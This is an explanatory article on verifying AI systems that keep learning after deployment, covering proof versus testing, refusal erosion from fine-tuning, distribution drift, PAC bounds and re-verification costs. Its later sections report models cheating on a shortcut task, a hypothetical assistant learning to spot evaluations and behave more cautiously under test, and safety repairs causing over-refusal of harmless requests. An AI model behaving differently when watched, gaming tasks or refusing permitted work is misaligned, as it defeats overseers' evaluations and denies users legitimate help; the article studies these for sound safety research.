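# Verifying systems that keep learning after deployment without starting again at every change

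## What does it mean to verify a system that keeps learning?

Verification means producing evidence, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Engineers who verify computer chips, flight controls and medical devices usually do most of the work before release, on one fixed version, while the system is not operating. This approach, called static verification, relies on the rarely stated assumption that people will use the same version the engineers examined.

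A learning system is a deployed system whose behaviour changes through its own experience or through frequent retraining on data from use. Evidence gathered before release describes the version that existed then, but a month later, or a few hours later for some products, people are using a different version.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags scans that appear to show a certain disease. At release, it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. Its maker retrains it every month on scans of the hospital's new patients. This example shows most of the difficulties, starting with what the 90% means.

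### Building the system right, and building the right system

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes verification as answering "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which it calls validity, as answering "Did I build the right system?" A system can pass the first test and fail the second. In an example the survey takes from a standard textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible can repeatedly dump out its container and clean up the same dirt. It meets its requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

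The hospital could make the same mistake if it required only high sensitivity. A program that flags every scan has a sensitivity of 100%, but it is useless because the doctors must still read every scan. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, and checking the program's sensitivity cannot reveal that this limit is missing. People have to supply the full requirement. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking proofs while a system runs, makes the general point that a checked step "does not supply a legitimate specification".

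Writing a specification for a learned component can be hard. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) give the example of the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, where it is unclear what a specification would look like. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement is easy to write down and does not mention machine learning.

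### Every result begins with "if"

A verification result has the form: if the environment satisfies the assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies the requirement. Seshia and colleagues lay out the same thing as a procedure with three inputs:

- a model of the system, S
- a model of its environment, E
- the property to verify, Φ

The verifier returns yes or no. Yes means that S, running in E, satisfies Φ. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails.

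A verified system can therefore still go wrong in two ways, as described in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The assumptions about the environment may be false, or the requirement may be a poor statement of what people wanted, as with the vacuum cleaner. In the hospital, the 90% holds for patients and scanners like those in the test. If the hospital buys a different make of scanner, the result is still true of the old conditions but no longer applies to the new ones, and the program's output may not show this.

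Correctness is easier to define for traditional software, because programmers can rely on a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it. There is no such model for a car in city traffic. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables of a rush-hour street, let alone model everything that could happen in it. When the environment is uncertain, formal verification usually errs on the safe side by allowing for more behaviour than could really occur, but in traffic this would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that the verification would be worthless.

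Learning adds a problem because it changes S itself. Call the version at release S₀ and the versions after each retraining S₁, S₂ and so on. A proof that S₀ satisfies Φ in E does not imply anything about S₁. According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers must either account for the learner's future changes in advance or verify the system incrementally as it changes. Much of the later work takes one of these approaches.

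### Proof and testing

A proof covers every input in a stated set and guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. The standard success story is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. For a neural network, the set is normally much smaller. A typical theorem is that no change to a given image below a certain size will change the network's answer.

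Testing checks a system's behavior on a sample of inputs. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson describe the goal for learned models as auditable evidence that a model will continue to meet its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. So testers must keep their test data separate from the training data, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without learning anything that applies to new ones.

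*Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026), a paper on software agents that acquire new skills, describes the weakness of testing: an action can "pass sampled inputs and fail elsewhere". Some of this uncertainty is easy to calculate. Suppose the hospital's test included 200 patients with the disease and the program flagged 180 of them, which gives the 90%. A true sensitivity anywhere between about 85% and 93% would fit that result reasonably well (this is the usual 95% confidence interval). Testing more patients of the same kinds would narrow the range, but it wouldn't show how well the program works on kinds of patients the sample left out. The calculation still assumes that future patients will resemble the sampled ones.

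Engineers can't prove that the program meets the hospital's main requirement, because a proof needs a mathematical statement of what must hold, and nobody has a formula for "this scan shows the disease". The hospital can only test the program on a collection of scans with known diagnoses and count how many it gets right. Proof could still establish narrower properties, such as stability under slight noise in the image.

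Formal verification also runs into severe problems of scale and specification when researchers apply it directly to large general-purpose models, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots. The paper favours concentrating proof on the parts around the model, where someone can state what correct behaviour is, and testing the rest.

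### What can change after release

The system's behaviour in use depends on its learned parameters, any stored material it reads while running, and the environment that supplies its inputs. Each can change after release, some much more often than others.

**Learned parameters**, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In most general-purpose models they stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may use feedback from users to train the next version, but they do so separately and evaluate that version before releasing it. An evaluation therefore stays valid, as far as the weights go, until the next release. The same piece found that continual learning at scale had not yet reached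 the most advanced models. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) still described the models behind today's agents as fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, updated.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe one exception in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Their company, Cursor, retrains and releases a code-suggestion model several times a day, which they call unusual. Many medical devices are at the other extreme. They are locked systems, which do not change after approval until someone has separately reviewed a new version. The hospital's program, which is retrained monthly, falls between the two.

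A model with frozen weights can still behave differently next week if its instructions, its notes from earlier sessions, the documents it can search or the tools it can call have changed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when the chatbot Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking the information up in a separate database. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, collect a lot of this stored material. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent that reads a file of standing instructions written by people and can also keep its own notes on corrections and preferences.

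Developers seem to adapt most agents without tuning the model's weights. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 70% of the production agents they studied relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Twenty of the 30 supported a common standard for connecting outside tools. Two products can therefore share a model and differ in nearly everything else, yet only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

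The Oxford piece distinguishes stored material from continual learning proper, with good reason. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights. Stored material can still have a large effect on behaviour. Tablan and colleagues gave a frozen model, Claude Sonnet 5, an external memory and had it work through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for itself. Its average success rate was 0.397, compared with 0.248 without the memory.

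The result calls for some caution because the agent was repeating tasks after seeing their solutions, and the authors work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, none of the agent's weights had changed, and anyone who verified it on its first day would have been wrong about it by the fourth attempt. For verification, therefore, an update is any change to what the system has learned, whether in its weights, memory, prompts or tools.

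**The environment** changes for every system, including locked ones, even when nobody touches the software. For example, the hospital may replace a scanner, or a new clinic may start sending it younger patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its makers verified it on. Testing on held-out data, though common, does little to expose this problem because the held-out data normally comes from the same source as the training data. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often discover such failures only after they occur in deployment.

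The hospital's program has no memory and takes no written instructions, so only its weights and its environment change. Even so, a drop in its sensitivity in June would be hard to explain, because the cause could be the May retraining, the new scanner, or both.

### Two simple strategies, and the methods between them

The simplest strategy is to verify the system once, at release, and rely on that result from then on. This is sound as long as neither the system nor its environment changes, but any learning puts the evidence in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update themselves after release, calls this the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time, because the benchmark report, the testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights. An operator can protect that evidence by forbidding updates,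 but then gives up the benefit of learning.

The opposite strategy is to verify everything again after each update. For the hospital, this means twelve full verifications a year, each with enough newly diagnosed patients to measure sensitivity properly. For a product that changes several times a day, it means a full verification every few hours. Tablan and colleagues list repeated evaluation and safety checks among the reasons weight updates are impractical for many organisations.

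Between these lie a number of methods, which engineers can combine:

- A certified region is a set of parameter values all of which are proved to meet a requirement, so that the system can go on learning as long as it stays inside.
- Proof reuse, which *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) discusses under the name of incremental verification, keeps whatever earlier verification work a change has left intact.
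- An acceptance gate is a rule that decides from evidence whether a proposed update replaces the current version.
- A guard, or shield, is a fixed and separately verified component that overrides the learner when its action would be unsafe.
- A runtime monitor observes the system in operation and reports when a requirement or an assumption no longer holds.
- An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes revising it as the system evolves.
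- A predetermined change control plan, which a regulator approves together with a medical device, lists the future changes that the maker may carry out without a new application.

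## Why does verification at release not last?

Even flawless evidence for a release can stop applying. Retraining replaces the version S₀ that engineers verified, real conditions drift from the environment E that they assumed, and people sometimes change their minds about the requirement Φ.

### Training on new data can spoil old behaviour

A neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so adjusting them for a new task can ruin an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error on the new examples. The calculation doesn't include the old examples, so it doesn't prevent shifts that make the network's answers to them worse.

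*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) includes a small demonstration in which a network learns to classify clusters of points, two classes at a time. With ordinary training, it loses the ability to classify the earlier classes as it learns the later ones. Similarly, if the hospital's scans from April and May include almost no patients with a rare form of the disease, the May retraining can lower the program's sensitivity to that form while its average performance improves.

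General-purpose models also learn through training to refuse harmful requests. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, no barrier separates the weights behind safe behaviour from the weights behind everything else. A model that can forget a skill could therefore also lose its learned tendency to refuse these requests.

### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular kind, can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 and gave 31.8% of them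 the worst grade.

Adding safety examples to the training data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, the rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning seemed consistently more vulnerable than other categories, so a spot check on other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

Newer models still have this problem. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, with each version trained on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. In 84 of the 138, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general instructions,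 it complied with 34% to 59% when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and with 54% to 84% when they trained all the weights.

Fine-tuning on general instruction collections caused most of the drop in refusals, while maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. But in one of the eight models, the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points, so a rule that maths data is safe would have failed there. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed typically changed compliance by about 5 points, and in one case by 26. A good result for one training run is therefore weak evidence about the next, even with the same model and data.

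The experiment also complicates the idea that fine-tuned models forget, because the information that a request was harmful was still present in models that went on to comply with it. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions, where it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly at the end of the request. Just before the answer began, though, the internal states for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones. A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects. A test report on refusals is out of date whether or not the model has forgotten anything, but a check that read the internal state only at the end of the request would have passed all of these models.

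These numbers come from models of up to 32 billion parameters, with other language models grading the answers. The numbers may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

### Several updates in a row

A learning system is updated many times, and the effect of each update can depend on the ones before it. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on average, and the final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on the science questions added 4.6 points when it came first, but 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last. Testing this update only on the original model would therefore have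 badly underestimated its effect after the other two.

Some of the change was an improvement. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, but only about 12% after the three tasks. Adding examples of refusals to the training could restore them, but it could also make a model refuse too much. In Mistral-7B, this cut compliance with harmful requests to 1.0% but raised refusals of the harmless requests from 13.0% to 66.4%. A repair can break a different requirement, so it needs verifying like any other update.

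A maker who checks only a system's performance may not notice that an update has made it less safe. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. Its score on those subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its score on a general knowledge test barely moved, but a combined safety score, covering refusals, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6.

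This degradation seems to vary with the training, so the suggestion in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) that it is a structural property of fine-tuning itself looks too strong. Most of the maths and medical training in Cao and colleagues' experiment did little harm. The training method matters as well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this preserved earlier abilities much better than training on supplied answers, at similar performance on the new task. Models forgot more when their behaviour on the new task moved further from the original, and reinforcement learning tended to move it less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that training on a model's own output causes less forgetting.

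The most direct counter-evidence on safety is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which reports that refusals and other guardrails held up on five safety benchmarks after reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer. But many products have no such check. Cursor's code-suggestion model, for instance, learns from whether users accept its suggestions.

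### The environment moves away from the assumptions

Suppose the hospital never retrains its program. The evidence can still expire, because E changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper about systems that learn by reinforcement, describe four ways this happens:

- Outside conditions shift, for example with the seasons or as hardware ages.
- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When Lyft's software sends a driver across town, that driver is no longer available for the next rider nearby.
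- Situations arise that never came up in training.
- People change the goal, perhaps because a regulation has changed.

A change of goal alters Φ, so new evidence may be needed even if the system and its environment have stayed the same. The system can also change its own environment, which makes E depend on S. For example, an engineer might test a new version of Lyft's software on last month's rides, but the old version's decisions partly determined where the drivers were, and the new version will put them somewhere else.

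Robots' bodies also change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a motion that works for one arm may be impossible for another. The task, the surroundings and the body can change together, which makes it hard to work out what needs adapting.

### Designers can't list the conditions in advance

Designers often can't verify a system from the start against assumptions broad enough to cover every condition it might meet, because they don't know what those conditions are. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* observes that this uncertainty is one reason they use learning, and that learning makes verification harder.

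Engineers can train a robot in simulation cheaply and safely, but what it learns often fails on the real machine because friction, mass and inertia are hard to model exactly, and real sensors have delays and noise that the simulator lacks. Behdin and colleagues argue that better simulation only delays these failures, because the real robot keeps wearing out.

So systems that need to learn also tend to be hard to verify. In checkers, by contrast, the environment is just a board and a fixed set of rules. Researchers have solved the game, which means they have a program whose play learning could not improve. A designer who could describe a city street as completely would have much less need for a car that learns.

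The survey mentions a partial solution: verifying that a system acts correctly given what it knows, without modelling the real environment. Such a proof would still hold on an unfamiliar street. But a car that hit a pedestrian after mistaking them for a shadow would also pass, because it is correct to drive through what the car believed was a shadow.

### A coding assistant over six months

The Oxford group uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how an evaluation could become outdated even if nobody does anything wrong. CodeBot's weights update as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. The group then presents three thought experiments about what could happen over the next six months, with no measurements to support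 them.

In the first scenario, capability drift, some of CodeBot's users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting software. The finding at release that it had limited ability to do so is now false, although nobody set out to teach it this. This scenario assumes the least of the three, because CodeBot is designed to learn from its users.

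The second is refusal erosion. Some users object when CodeBot refuses, perhaps saying that they test security for a living, and many of them are telling the truth. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give way to most objections, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. The fine-tuning experiments make this more plausible because they show that refusals can weaken without malicious data. But they used fixed datasets, so they don't show whether live user feedback would have this effect.

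In the third scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write formally and probe systematically, and CodeBot becomes more cautious in response to those patterns than it is in everyday use. This would be the hardest change to catch, because rerunning the original tests would give reassuring results. More testing might even make the problem worse if CodeBot also learns from its conversations with evaluators, because each round would give it more examples of what a test looks like.

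The group suggests remedies, including limits on how far a model may drift before someone evaluates it again, but describes none of them as fully developed.

### Could engineers verify the learning algorithm instead?

If each version expires, perhaps engineers should verify the process that produces the versions. Statistical learning theory offers results of this kind, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds. The simplest one in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, concerns a single fixed program tested on n examples that played no part in building it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

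true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

"Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to the margin given by the square root. The hospital's program missed 20 of 200 patients with the disease, a measured error of 10%. With δ set at 5%, the margin is about 8.7 percentage points, so the true error is at most about 18.7%, unless the sample was unlucky.

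That covers one program. A learning algorithm chooses among many after seeing the data, and it may choose one that did well on those examples only by chance. To allow for this, the proof adds up the chance of a misleading result over all M programs the algorithm could choose. The margin becomes √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ), and the bound holds for all M programs at once. This makes the idea attractive for a learning system, because the guarantee already covers whichever program the algorithm picks.

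Because the margin depends on the logarithm of M, it widens only modestly when M is small. With 1,000 candidate programs and the same 200 patients, the margin is about 16 points. But a neural network with ten million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings. To get the margin down to 5 points, the hospital would need about 22 billion patients with the disease. More refined bounds require far fewer patients than this crude count, but the Future of Life Institute's 2015 survey still described the samples needed as prohibitively large.

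The bound's assumptions are a bigger problem for a deployed learner than sample size. The bound holds only if the examples are independent of one another and future cases come from the same unchanging source. According to the textbook, its results are not valid otherwise, for example when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is used on Twitter.

The hospital could easily break both assumptions. A new scanner changes the source of the data. A loss of independence is harder to notice. Suppose doctors order further tests mainly for the patients the program flags. Then it is mainly those patients who receive confirmed diagnoses, which the next retraining uses. Each version's flags would partly determine the next version's training data, and the patients an earlier version missed would tend to be absent.

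Theorists have tried to relax these assumptions. *Prospective Learning* (2024) treats PAC learning as the special case in which the process generating the data does not change over time. Other bounds allow the data to drift by a limited amount. According to *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025), these bounds limit change from outside but do not model the learner's own effect on its environment. That paper adds this effect as a separate term. Any such guarantee is only as reliable as the maker's estimate of the drift, and future drift is hard to predict.

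*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how researchers use PAC-Bayes bounds, a type of PAC bound, to certify that a robot's learned behaviour will work in environments it has not seen. The certification requires the new environments to come from the same source as the training ones. The method therefore suits a robot that will work in many similar warehouses better than one whose warehouse keeps changing.

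### Should the system simply stay frozen?

The other response is to forbid learning after release. Engineers can test a fixed system at length and record how it fails, and the record remains an accurate description of the software. Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed system is enough where the environment is simple and stable, as in checkers. They argue that elsewhere it gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, and then starts getting worse again.

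The researchers illustrate this with a simulated pendulum that a program must swing upright and hold there. One program kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy and ran it without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the program that kept learning. On a pendulum whose joint gradually rusted, the saved copies failed because they had never learned to push hard enough. The same pattern appeared over 30 repetitions.

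Commercial evidence also supports this. Lyft's continually learning system added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Cursor's model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that frozen systems are safer by arguing that a frozen system either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which brings its own risks. They are right about unsafe degradation wherever conditions change, as the rusting pendulum illustrates. But the pendulum example and the two companies' figures measure performance, and don't show that a system that keeps learning stays within a safety requirement. A model that gives in to more requests might well please more users, as in the CodeBot scenario. Lyft itself ran extensive experiments, alternating between the old and new systems, before it released the new one everywhere.

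The case for continuous learning depends heavily on the quality of the feedback. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that keep receiving a trustworthy measure of their performance. Lyft can see within the hour whether a ride took place. The hospital may wait months to learn that its program missed a patient, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere. Learning continuously from such late and incomplete feedback could make the program worse, so the case for freezing it between reviews is much stronger at the hospital than at Lyft.

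Freezing the program also makes failures easier to explain, since it rules out recent retraining as the cause. But the hospital would still have to retrain it eventually, after enough new scanners and new kinds of patients had arrived, and the retrained program would need its own evidence.

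## Why not verify the whole system again after every update?

If every retrained version needs its own evidence, repeating the full verification each time would seem safest. Whether that is feasible depends mainly on the system's size and how often it changes.

### Exact proof is hard even for small networks

Many neural networks consist largely of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off states, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any input that produces that combination breaks the requirement. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

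A clever method can skip most of these cases on most networks, but probably not on all. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any allowed input breaks the requirement is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed bad input, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. One of those is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

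To see why, turn a formula into a network. Suppose the formula has m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and all of them must hold. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. A few ReLUs can then compute:

- a score for each clause, here min(1, a + b + (1 − c)), which is 0 if the inputs make all three terms false and 1 if they make at least one true
- a penalty for each variable, min(a, 1 − a), which is zero only when the input is exactly 0 or 1

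The network's output is the sum of the scores minus the sum of the penalties. It reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving that the output always stays below m therefore proves that the formula can't be satisfied. A fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for satisfiability, and every known solver takes exponential time in the worst case.

Networks trained for real tasks are usually easier to verify than this. Verifiers first calculate the range of values each unit can take over the allowed inputs. A unit whose total is always positive, or always negative, has only one possible state, so the verifier splits the problem into cases only for the other units, and only when necessary.

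The annual contest VNN-COMP gives an idea of what the tools attempt in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools ran on rented machines with at most one graphics processor and were given 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Many were about whether slight noise in an image can change the network's answer. The time limit averaged about two and a half minutes per question.

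| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Combined time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability controller | 275 | 80 | 0.6 hours |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 6 hours |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 6 hours |

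These are time limits, not solving times, and a tool that ran out of time scored nothing for that question. Some of the narrowest questions were about the largest network, and a few of these allow changes to only one pixel. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe the same trade-off in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, where the methods they reviewed could handle only small networks or only a few changing inputs.

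Of the contest's networks, the two transformers are the most similar to today's general-purpose models, which have billions of weights. These transformers have only two or three layers, because their designers shrank them to make verification easier, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

Suppose the maker of the hospital's program wants to prove that slight noise never changes its answer on 200 known scans. At 100 seconds per scan, the limit for the classifiers with 100 classes, this takes at most about five and a half hours on one machine. Some checks would probably end without a result, and the proofs would cover only images very close to those 200. The maker could still do this once a month, but with updates every five hours, the network would be replaced before a run of that length finished. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*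 (2021) reports speed-ups of up to 100 times from reusing earlier results after a change instead of starting from scratch.

### The report arrives 67 versions late

Most evaluations of large systems are tests, and they take days or weeks. Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks and the system is updated every five hours, roughly as often as Cursor's code-suggestion model. In those 336 hours the system is updated about 67 times, so the first report describes a version that is already about 67 updates old. If the evaluators immediately start again with the version then in use, they finish the next report about 67 updates later. After the first report, the newest evidence therefore always describes a version between about 67 and 134 updates old.

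The maker could instead hold back every version until its own evaluation is complete. Users would get only verified versions, but about 67 evaluations would have to run at the same time, each with its own staff. Everything the system learned would also reach users two weeks late. And the feedback used to train each new version would come from people using a version 67 updates older, whose mistakes the new version might no longer make.

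Cutting the evaluation to under five hours would solve the timing problem, but it would mean dropping any checks that take longer, which are usually the ones people do.

Verifying the whole system again after every update is much easier for the maker of the hospital's system. It retrains the system monthly and each evaluation takes two weeks, so holding back each version until it has been evaluated delays its release by two weeks and never requires more than one evaluation at a time.

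### Experts and diagnoses are scarce

More computers don't help much when the work needs experts, such as red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures before someone else does. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Institute's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, roughly 40 times as long.

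Stronger safeguards make each repetition take longer, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless it lasted about as long as a successful one would have. In the five-hour example, the red-teamers could still be looking for their first universal jailbreak when the next version replaced the one they were attacking.

The hospital is limited by how quickly it can collect diagnosed cases. Suppose it scans 5,000 patients a month and 1% of them have the disease. That gives it 50 cases a month, so collecting 200 new cases for a test takes four months, even if every diagnosis comes immediately. By then, the maker will have retrained the program four times.

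A patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on the version of the program, so the maker can test each new version on old scans. This avoids the wait, but the old scans come from the old scanner and the old mix of patients. The maker may also lose access to them, for instance if an agreement with the hospital ends. That loss would be especially unfortunate if the program might forget what it had learned, because only old scans may show that it has become worse at detecting a rare form of the disease.

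### A test wears out with use

Reusing the same test also makes its results less trustworthy. Suppose the maker trains 20 candidate versions, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, tests them on the same 200 patients and releases the one with the highest score. If the candidates make their mistakes on different patients, luck alone will lift the best score to about 94%. The effect is smaller if they tend to miss the same patients.

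Even without cheating, developers who look at each month's result and adjust the next retraining will gradually fit the program to those 200 patients. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on systems that improve themselves, therefore separates the tests that help developers choose a candidate from the fresh evidence used to decide whether to adopt it. Errors can still accumulate over a long series of such decisions. The hospital's fresh evidence must come from newly diagnosed patients, and it has few of them.

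General-purpose models raise a further problem because they can recognise that they are being tested, which may or may not change how they act. To look for an effect, Anthropic examined internal readings from Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), these figures don't measure how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

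A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an extra line at the start telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the previous version, Fable 5.1.

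The experiment took a couple of days and the figures come from a single, rather obvious trap, so peralice calls the result tentative. It also doesn't show that repeated testing made the model more alert, which is what happens in the third CodeBot scenario. But if the result holds up, the same test meant something different for two successive versions. A drop in cheating from one version to the next could mean that the model had become more honest, or only that it had become better at spotting tests.

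### A machine that proves every change first

In the ideal form of full re-verification, a system changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It runs its ordinary program alongside a search for proofs. When the search proves that rewriting the machine's code is more useful than continuing with the current code, the machine makes the rewrite. Continuing includes searching for better rewrites, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement if waiting would be more useful.

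Wu and colleagues point out that this design can cope with uncertainty, because a machine can prove things about probabilities. In practice, it is hard to supply the model of the world and the proof for a complex learning system. At the hospital, the machine would need a theorem about the scans of future patients. It would most likely never find one, so it would never make any update, harmful or useful.

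Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. A new version takes over only if it scores higher on enough test cases, with a limited risk of error. Even this weaker evidence can take a long time to collect. One of their simpler tests has a 5% risk of accepting a version that is no better. By their formula, it needs about 180,000 test cases to guarantee an 80% chance of accepting a version that is better by one percentage point. At 50 diagnosed patients a month, the hospital would need 300 years to collect that many. A five-point improvement would take 12 years. More efficient tests can use fewer cases, especially when the old and new versions rarely disagree, but small improvements remain hard to confirm.

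There is also a logical obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited computing time. It arises when the successor relies on proofs too. Suppose the machine reasons from a set of axioms, T, and is considering a successor that acts on whatever it can prove from T. To trust this successor in general, the machine would like to prove the following for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

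By Löb's theorem, if T can prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" for some φ, then T can already prove φ. A machine that proved this sentence for every φ could therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1, so its axioms would contradict each other. When φ is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* treats this as a difficulty for systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and leaves open whether anyone can overcome it. A machine can sometimes prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

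The obstacle doesn't affect the hospital's program, which doesn't prove anything, or other systems that a separate verifier checks from outside. Wu and colleagues similarly keep the evaluator and the acceptance rule in a protected layer that updates can't rewrite, and a change to that layer needs its own justification. This leaves the system less free to change itself than Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can also rewrite its proof search.

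### AI has made some proofs cheap

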